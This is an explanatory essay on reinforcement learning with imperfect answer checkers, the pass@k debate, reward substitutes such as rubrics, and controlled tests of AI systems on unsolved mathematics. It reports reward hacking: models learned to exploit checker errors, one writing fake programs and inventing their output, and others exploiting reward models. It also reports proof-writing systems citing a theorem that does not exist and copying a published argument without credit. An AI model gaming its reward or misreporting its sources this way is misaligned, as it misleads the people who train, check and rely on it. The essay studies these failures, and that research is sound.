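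The two rows with *t* − *f* = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. One reason is that the full method divides by *σ*, the standard deviation of the checker's scores, so the gap between right and wrong answers becomes (*t* − *f*)/*σ*. When most attempts are wrong, *σ* is much larger for a checker that passes 70% of the wrong answers than for one that rejects 70% of the few right ones. At the model's starting success rate, the formula gives a gap more than twice as large for the checker that wrongly rejects.

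Other experiments give mixed support. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), adding 10% false acceptances lowered a small model's average score on six tests by 1.6 points, while adding 10% false rejections lowered it by 0.6. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tried 25 combinations of the two error rates in code training and found little damage unless both were high. But it used one random seed and says its results do not establish which kind of error is worse in general.

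Models also differ more than the formula predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems after training with reversed scores on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although *t* − *f* was still 0.4.

In another experiment, training with random scores improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same set of problems by 21.4 points, although the formula predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest more than half the time, so training may have brought out answers it had already seen. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

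### Mistakes a model can learn to exploit

A model cannot learn to cause a checker's random mistakes, because nothing about the answer predicts them. But many mistakes in practice are *systematic*, meaning they depend on something about the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts were right. If the checker also passes one wrong answer because it contains a certain phrase, three attempts score 1, and each gets an advantage of about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the phrase as strongly as it reinforces the correct reasoning. If the phrase spreads to every attempt, they all score 1 and the model stops learning.

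Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program could always compute the true answer. They then made the checker pass any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

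The models learned other behaviour along with the words. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany right answers. A common behaviour that accompanied wrong answers was the most damaging.

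The checker's average error rate did not predict the outcome well. In one test, the checker accepted wrong numbers slightly above or below the true answer, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it wrongly passed fewer answers at first, but the model ended up worse, possibly because training pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

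Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

These were artificial errors in a simple task, and models do not always exploit a real weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that passed some faulty programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of three model families. Which errors remain in a checker can matter more than how many. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that two repairs to a checker could remove the same number of errors and still lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

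A developer may not notice the problem from the training scores. Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer but accepts some wrong ones. Early in training it accepts 40% of a model's answers, and 90% of those are right. Later it accepts 60%, but only half of those are right. The average score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, while the share of all answers that are right has fallen from 36% to 30%.

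Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), prove that more detailed records from the same checker cannot, in general, reveal whether it has accepted wrong answers. Two cases can have the same answers and the same scores, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Because the training records are identical, no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues show that such audits can reduce accepted errors without sacrificing right answers, provided the correction is strong enough.

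An audit may take a few minutes when a mathematics problem has a known answer, but auditing a new theory in a field with forty specialists may require knowledge that the field lacks.

### When most candidate answers are wrong

Even without exploitable errors, a checker's verdict means much less when right answers are rare. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and someone gives it 1,000 candidate answers:

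| | Half are right | One in a hundred is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 450 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 | about 50 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 95% | 15% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, there are so many wrong answers that the 5% it passes outnumber all the right ones. In general, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

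*tp* / [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is now the share of candidates that are right.

A hard open question probably resembles the second column. Specialists have usually tried the obvious answers already, and for many questions, plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A model can produce candidates much faster than people can examine them. If it keeps generating answers until the checker passes one, that answer will be wrong about 85% of the time in the second column.

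Nobody knows what share of the answers to an open question are right, and one in a hundred is only an illustration. A strong model on a well-chosen problem might do much better. But a checker's record on questions with known answers can't settle the matter, because the share of right answers to those questions may be much higher.

Even if the checker passed all ten right answers in the second column, it would hardly help, because an accepted answer would still have only about a 17% chance of being right. To raise that chance to 95%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are valuable partly because they pass almost no invalid proofs.

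A second checker would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. An answer accepted by two such checkers would have about a 77% chance of being right, and one accepted by three about 98%. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges made such similar mistakes that their votes counted for about as much as two independent votes.

Checkers may also be less accurate on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite another study, in which a checker without an answer key rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

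Rare success also weakens training. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the checker in the table keeps about 85% of a perfect checker's signal when half the attempts are right. When one in a hundred is right, it keeps only about 36%, because the wrong answers it accepts add so much to the spread of the scores.

### What the theory leaves open

The simple theory of checker errors assumes that errors on different attempts are unrelated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier analyses make this assumption. Real checkers often fail repeatedly on the same question, for instance because they do not recognise one way of writing its answer. Gupta and Joshi also point out that no equivalent theory exists for errors a model can exploit under GRPO. Moya and colleagues cover part of this gap, but they analyse a smoother, idealised form of training with a checker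 that never rejects a right answer.

A larger uncertainty is *transfer*, or improvement on kinds of tasks the model was not trained on. Rad and colleagues analyse each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on algebra can change what it writes about Alzheimer's disease.

The change might be useful. A model that learns to test a claim on a small example, or to abandon an approach that is not working, might do the same when it discusses a disease. But it might also learn methods that work only in mathematics, or become more confident without becoming more accurate. The formulas for *t* and *f* do not predict which of these will happen.

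Wei expects AI to be much better at tasks that are easy to check. Karpathy thinks that ability at other tasks has to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation. If generalisation is weak, Wei's five conditions should predict fairly well which sciences AI will be good at. If it is strong, training on mathematics and code could improve a model's work even in fields without a good checker, though people in those fields would still need some way to tell that it had improved.

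## Training experiments with and without reliable checkers

If the theory is right, a reliable checker should make a large difference to training. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing the results. They often start from a *base model*, which has gone through pretraining but little or no further training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model saw no worked solutions and learned only from scores that a program gave its answers. The program compared each mathematical answer with an answer key and ran each piece of code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit for using the required format. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and the company used group relative policy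 optimization to update the model based on the scores.

During 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the rate to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own reasoning, although nobody had directly trained it to do so.

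This is a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek did not report training a copy of the model with a deliberately worse checker, so we cannot tell from the result how much of the gain depended on accurate scores. The base model also had a good start, because its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's experience outside mathematics fits Wei's conditions fairly well. Tests of large software projects took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning on such projects, and the model improved little at them. For general requests, DeepSeek used a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. It used these rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage, because in longer runs the model being trained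 learned to exploit them.

The final version, DeepSeek-R1, scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to everyday requests, while the early version scored 24.7%. Both versions scored about 30% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The extra training evidently changed how the model answered much more than which facts it could recall.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

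A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

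| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one attempt (pass@1) | 5% | 45% |
| Success within 100 attempts (pass@100) | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as likely to be right on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

Researchers don't know the true success rates, so they estimate them from a batch of attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, the estimate of pass@4 is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the eight include at least one right answer. Of the 70 ways to draw four, 15 miss both right answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

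Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a pattern like the one in the table in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained on school and competition problems using an answer key. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Results on code and visual problems followed the same pattern.

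Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They contrasted it with *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

The base model could have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the questions that the models rarely got right. The base model had solved seven such AIME questions. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of the other six had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. This is good evidence against pure luck, but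 it covers very few questions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The base model caught up as before on the usual measure, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter one at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

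Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers might improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound attempts will on average score above the group's mean, and training will reinforce them. This holds even if errors sometimes cancel out to give a right answer, as long as such cases are the exception.

The weak point is that a model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had too many long solutions to read by hand, so they ran an 8-billion-parameter model several times on each one and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. That model had learned from the solutions of a later DeepSeek-R1 model, so it may have accepted the orderly style that this training produces more readily than the untidy work of a base model. The stricter measure also showed no improvement on Minerva, and little on two easier tests.

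Even a trained model can reach right answers through poor reasoning. Late in a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or has any effect on it.

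### The dispute in 2026

Several experiments have since repeated the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on single attempts from 37.7% to 54.6%, averaged over six tests, but its success rate within 64 attempts stayed at exactly 77.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19. The trained version still failed to solve any of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, although thirty problems are too few to settle the general question.

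The total number of problems a model can solve may stay flat even as it learns to solve some and loses the ability to solve others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), after standard training, a model could solve 5.4% of problems that it could not solve before, but could no longer solve 6.3% that it previously could. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) traces the losses to repeated practice on problems the model already solves. Most of the gains came early in training, while the losses kept accumulating. A model's pass@256 can therefore fall even if it has learned to solve new problems.

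The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised its success rate both on single attempts and within 32 attempts. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions to the training questions, reinforcement learning improved only its single-attempt success rate.

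The clearest gains come from a different kind of task, answering questions by searching through documents. *KARL* (2026) trained models to do this, and their performance improved however many attempts they were allowed per question. The trained model also solved some questions that the original had failed on every attempt, which the team had left out of the training. A model that searches gets new information as it works, so it can learn from more than its own earlier reasoning.

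I would expect much to depend on what counts as new, and one line of work makes that idea precise.

 

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes having individual skills from being able to combine them, and cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught a model combinations it had not produced before. A new proof is often a new combination of known steps, so such training could help with an open problem even if it taught the model no new steps. A 2026 overview, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

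The practical value of a high pass@k also depends on having a checker. Lean can identify any valid formal proof among a model's thousand attempts, but somebody would have to recognise the right theory among a thousand about an extinct language family. Without a checker, the model's usefulness depends on how often its first answer is right. Reinforcement learning improves that rate, but it has done so most clearly in subjects where a checker exists.

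### From mathematics to other subjects

That makes transfer important. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training questions and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 questions from mathematics competitions, a mixture of mostly scientific subjects, or everyday conversation. The reward came either from a check against the answer key or from a reward model that was trained on people's preferences and had no access to the key.

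| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed subjects, answer key | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

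Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's coding, although the training questions contained almost no programming. More surprisingly, training on conversation improved its mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an answer key helped most on the hardest problems. On three years of AIME questions, the base model scored 7.7%, the model trained on conversation 11.7%, and the model trained on mathematics with the key 14.3%.

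This may mean that a checker hardly matters for most mathematics, but there are other explanations. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise correct reasoning, which would make it a checker of sorts. Some Qwen models have also improved at mathematics after training with random scores, so a Qwen model's improvement is weak evidence that the reward was informative.

The science column is the most relevant to other fields and the least encouraging. It shows scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Training with an answer key left the score unchanged or lowered it, even when the training questions were mostly scientific. But the test has only 198 questions, so the gap between 43.4% and 49.0% is 11 questions.

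Programs scored the mathematics and code. Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the conversations, and it may have favored the same kinds of answers as the reward model. After a correction for length and formatting, the model trained on conversation still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0% to 62.8%.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, went much further and trained a model on a single question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on the same problem for 140 steps, with a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. One of their problems concerns a polygon with 100 corners whose *x*-coordinates add up to 2009. Joining the midpoints of its sides makes a second polygon, and repeating this makes a third. The task is to find the sum of the third polygon's *x*-coordinates. The answer is still 2009, because taking midpoints does not change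 the total.

After this training, the model's average score across eight subject groups rose from 6.4% to 27.7%. Training on MATH, a collection of thousands of competition problems, raised it only to 19.5%. In biology, training on the polygon problem raised the score from 5.1% to 51.7%.

A question about polygons cannot have taught the model any biology. Many of the biology questions were multiple choice, with at most about ten options, so a score of 5.1% is worse than guessing. The base model probably didn't give its answers in a form that the marking program could read. Li and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they included the polygon problem in the prompt as an example, without any training, the average score rose to 19.4% and the biology score to 38.7%. Training raised scores further, but much of the improvement came from drawing out what the model already knew.

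Li and colleagues also had language models write problems that combine several sciences, and used the answers the models agreed on. The problem they selected asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all 30 hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. On the figures given, breaking the bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, and each photon supplies the equivalent of about 299. Two photons fall just short, so the answer should be 3, but the answer printed with the question is 2. Li and colleagues report that this question still improved the model more than the natural problems did. If training used that wrong answer, the improvement cannot have come from learning correct science.

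### Training for proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than sums but easier to check than scientific theories. Experts usually agree on whether a proof is right, but a program cannot check it by comparing it with a number in an answer key. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs that solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model had the same time limits as the students and no internet or other tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs.

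Two members of the team, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, described the work in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Hsu said that earlier reasoning models had been good at tasks that were easy to verify, and that an important part of the project was "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". The team also let the model work for hours instead of minutes. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Wei took as an early sign that it could identify problems it couldn't solve.

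When asked in the interview how they trained the model, Wei said only that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour. The interview does not identify the base model or the training problems, or explain how the grading worked. The result shows that a model can learn to write proofs that people accept, but not whether a new way of grading was responsible or would work where experts disagree.

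### Rubrics

Rubrics as Rewards is one published method for training a model without an answer key. A model judge scores each attempt against a list of criteria for a good answer. For a medical answer, the criteria might include mentioning a dangerous side effect and telling the patient when to seek help.

A model trained against a fixed rubric can learn to exploit it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The model's training score rose steadily, but its stories did not consistently improve when compared with the original model's.

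Motwani and colleagues therefore changed the rubric during training. They began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half the weight and dividing the other half among the older ones. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story that beat five of the seven others scored 5/7. Their method relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. On FictionBench, a test of creative writing, the model trained with the changing rubric won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with a fixed rubric won 57.5%. On another writing test the two were almost level, at 80.9 and 80.3.

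GPT-5.2 judged FictionBench, but Motwani and colleagues also had people compare the new method with the original model, and the new method won 70.5% of those comparisons. Among these substitutes, this is the best evidence that the improvement did not depend on a single model's judgments. Readers' preferences are arguably what matters for fiction, but not for a scientific theory, since readers can prefer a well-written theory that is false.

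The same method raised scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%. A rubric can capture much of the established medical knowledge needed here because doctors know what a safe answer should contain. Writing a rubric for the cause of Alzheimer's disease would be much harder. A criterion such as "explains why some people with amyloid have no dementia" would reward any theory that addresses the evidence, even a wrong one.

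### Comparing answers with a model answer

Another substitute compares each attempt with an existing good answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model pick out the keywords in such reference answers and write small programs to check stylistic features such as length. An attempt earned credit for containing the keywords in the right order and for passing the style checks.

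They trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 open-ended requests and compared several rewards. These are the averages over five tests of how well the models followed instructions and answered requests:

| Training reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random scores | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Rubric with a model judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
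| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Random scores helped little here, so the content of the reward mattered. But imitating the reference answers also worked well. With ten times as many examples, imitation brought the smaller model to 30.5 and the larger one to 38.5.

Models judged some of these tests. One test used GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to the model that wrote the reference answers and might favour answers that resemble that model's. But the method also did best among the rewards on IFEval, where programs check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, so the improvement did not come only from the judges' preferences.

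Checking an answer's keywords and their order doesn't show whether it is true. "Amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease" and "Amyloid is not what causes Alzheimer's disease" contradict each other but contain the same keywords in the same order.

### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignored the answer altogether and rewarded the structure of the reasoning. Their program sorts the sentences of a solution into groups of similar steps, such as planning, calculating and checking, and links two groups whenever the model moves from one to the other. The reward is

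*C*/2 + 1/(1 + *L*)

where *C* measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and *L* is the average number of links between two groups. If a solution goes from planning to calculating to checking and stops, *C* is 0 and *L* is 4/3, so the reward is about 0.43. If it then returns from checking to planning, all three groups are linked and the reward is 1.

Surprisingly, training Qwen3-4B on old AIME problems with the structure reward raised its average on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% it reached with an answer key. These were single training runs, so the small difference between them means little. With a small Llama model, the structure reward raised the average by about 2 points and the answer key by 4.6.

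Wang and colleagues scored the mathematics answers against answer keys. For open-ended tasks, they used three model judges and no human raters. On WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, the same trained model's score rose by 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 5. The judges' scales are not directly comparable, but all three scored the model higher after training.

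A solution that argues from a false premise can have the same form as a sound one. Wang and colleagues accept that a model could exploit the reward. They found no sign of a collapse in their mathematics tests, but one would be hard to notice in a field with no answer key.

### Training a model to check itself

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded some copies for solving the problems and others only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right.

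Learning to check answers made the models about as good at solving problems as direct practice did, but learning to solve problems did not reliably make them better at checking. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six tests after learning to check and 38.9% after learning to solve. The version that learned to check needed only about a quarter as much text.

The final scores came from answer keys, so they didn't depend on a judge's taste. But the keys also provided the training signal, because a program used them to mark each of the model's verdicts right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make good use of a checker in a new way, but it doesn't show whether a model can do without one.

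The resulting checkers were not very accurate either. The best one correctly judged 69.5% of another model's solutions. If it were equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, and only one candidate answer in a hundred were right, about 2% of the answers it accepted would be right.

### Cause and effect, mostly in small models

When two copies of a model differ only in the reward used to train them, a large and repeatable difference between them must come from the reward. Surveys and case reports cannot establish cause and effect so directly. However, most of the models in these experiments are small. Even the 32-billion-parameter training run by Wen and colleagues took more than two weeks on 32 processors, and it did not fully reproduce the published result it was based on. The strongest commercial models may not respond in the same way.

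The most informative tests of a substitute for a reliable checker withhold the answer key during training and use it only to grade the model at the end, as Wang and colleagues did in mathematics. If the model then gets more answers right, the substitute has worked on those questions. Questions that nobody has answered can't be tested this way because they have no answer key. A reward that trains a model to answer algebra questions correctly might only train it to write persuasively about Alzheimer's disease, and these experiments can't show whether it does.

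## Controlled tests on unpublished and unsolved mathematics

Mathematicians can often recognise a valid proof even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. This lets researchers test AI on problems with no published solution, including problems nobody has solved.

AI companies have announced many solutions to such problems, but the announcements don't show how often the systems succeed. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao listed four shortcomings of this evidence, summarised in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped the system. Some or all of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add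 that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

Because of the first shortcoming alone, five announced proofs could be the result of ten attempts or ten thousand.

An embarrassing incident in October 2025 illustrates the last of Tao's points. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found solutions that were already in print. Bloom explained that "open" on the website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil had presented them as new solutions, and he deleted the post.

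In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website listed as open. A model judge screened the answers and left 212 candidates, of which human experts could clearly grade 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong, and another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend. Only 13 answered the intended question, and eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. That left five apparently new results, or 0.7% of the 700 problems.

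Right answers were again rare, with only 6.5% of the graded candidates both correct and relevant, although the model judge had passed all of them. Feng and colleagues also concluded that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### Solving a problem or finding its solution

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested directly how much a published solution helps. In *OpenFrontiers*, they gave seven models 40 mathematics problems that were first solved in 2026. The models had three hours per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean.

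No model solved more than 7 of the 40 problems without internet access, but the best solved 27 with access to the live web. Across all models, 167 of the 181 successes with web access came after the model had fetched a page containing the solution.

A Lean proof for one Erdős problem, written by a Google DeepMind system, had been online since April 2026. The models failed all 28 attempts at the problem without live web access. With access, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or a forum thread that linked to the proof.

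Cutting off the internet doesn't remove contamination completely, because a model may have seen the solution in training. AI systems are also producing more of the solutions. Yao and colleagues collected 110 recently solved problems, including these 40, and AI systems were credited with the key mathematics in the published solutions to 55 of them. A later model from the same company could have learned from that work. The best closed-book model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had solved 4 of the 15 problems left after Yao and colleagues excluded such cases and any problems solved before the model's training data ended.

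The closed-book scores partly reflect how long the models worked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. When the testing software showed them how much time remained and restarted them, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 2 to 7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0 to 4. A model can therefore score low on a research problem because it stopped early, even if it could have done better.

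### First Proof becomes a controlled test

First Proof takes its problems from mathematicians' unpublished work to avoid published solutions. In February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems in its first batch for a week, and mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board instead of formally grading them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the models collectively solved at least six. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

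OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present, and that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Outsiders could learn from the submissions that AI had produced some correct proofs, but not how often a single attempt would succeed.

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that each system received the ten problems once and had up to 24 hours to answer without human help. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the authors tried their problems, with a 30-minute limit, on several public models, which solved none of the final ten.

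One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, for instance to split up a problem and check drafts. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mostly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, two or three to each. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they didn't know which system had written each one. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. They counted an error as minor if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to correct it without anyone reviewing the correction.

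The first two ratings counted as passes:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical failure on a problem that both other GPT-based systems solved. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem too, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven". Technical faults also affected Momus, so its result may understate its ability.

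ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed one more problem.

### What the referees found

How long a problem had taken people did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. One problem, about whether certain elements of a lattice can be broken into smaller parts, had taken its authors four to five months of serious work, but two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress towards a full solution.

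Some of the proofs were original. One problem was to determine whether a randomly disturbed heat equation could have more than one stable pattern of long-run behaviour. ProofCouncil proved that it could not. Its proof took a different approach from the human authors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

The unsuccessful solutions often contained meticulous detail on routine steps but little on the hardest step, which was sometimes justified by "standard arguments". One proof included an explanation of why (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1.

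Many answers gave citations that did not support their claims. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. On the heat equation, the same system cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only "almost everywhere", a weaker condition that allows exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

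These faults are especially troublesome at the edge of expert knowledge, because only someone who knows which step is hard, or has read the cited paper, is likely to notice what is missing. A reader who knows the field moderately well can check the routine steps and may gain confidence when they all turn out to be correct.

The organisers also found that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved a conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. He then set a similar problem about surfaces built from triangles that can change shape. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Two copied his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument.

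Schwartz had worked on the original conjecture on and off for about four years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the published solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly. Solving the new problem is therefore evidence that AI can recognise and adapt a relevant proof, but not that it could have found the original idea.

Resemblance to published work wasn't enough by itself. Another problem, about von Neumann algebras (a kind of infinite-dimensional system of matrices), had a solution modelled on a published argument about groups, but adapting that argument required several difficult extra steps, and no system completed the adaptation. Ten problems are too few to measure how much resemblance matters, especially since the organisers had already removed problems that followed easily from known results.

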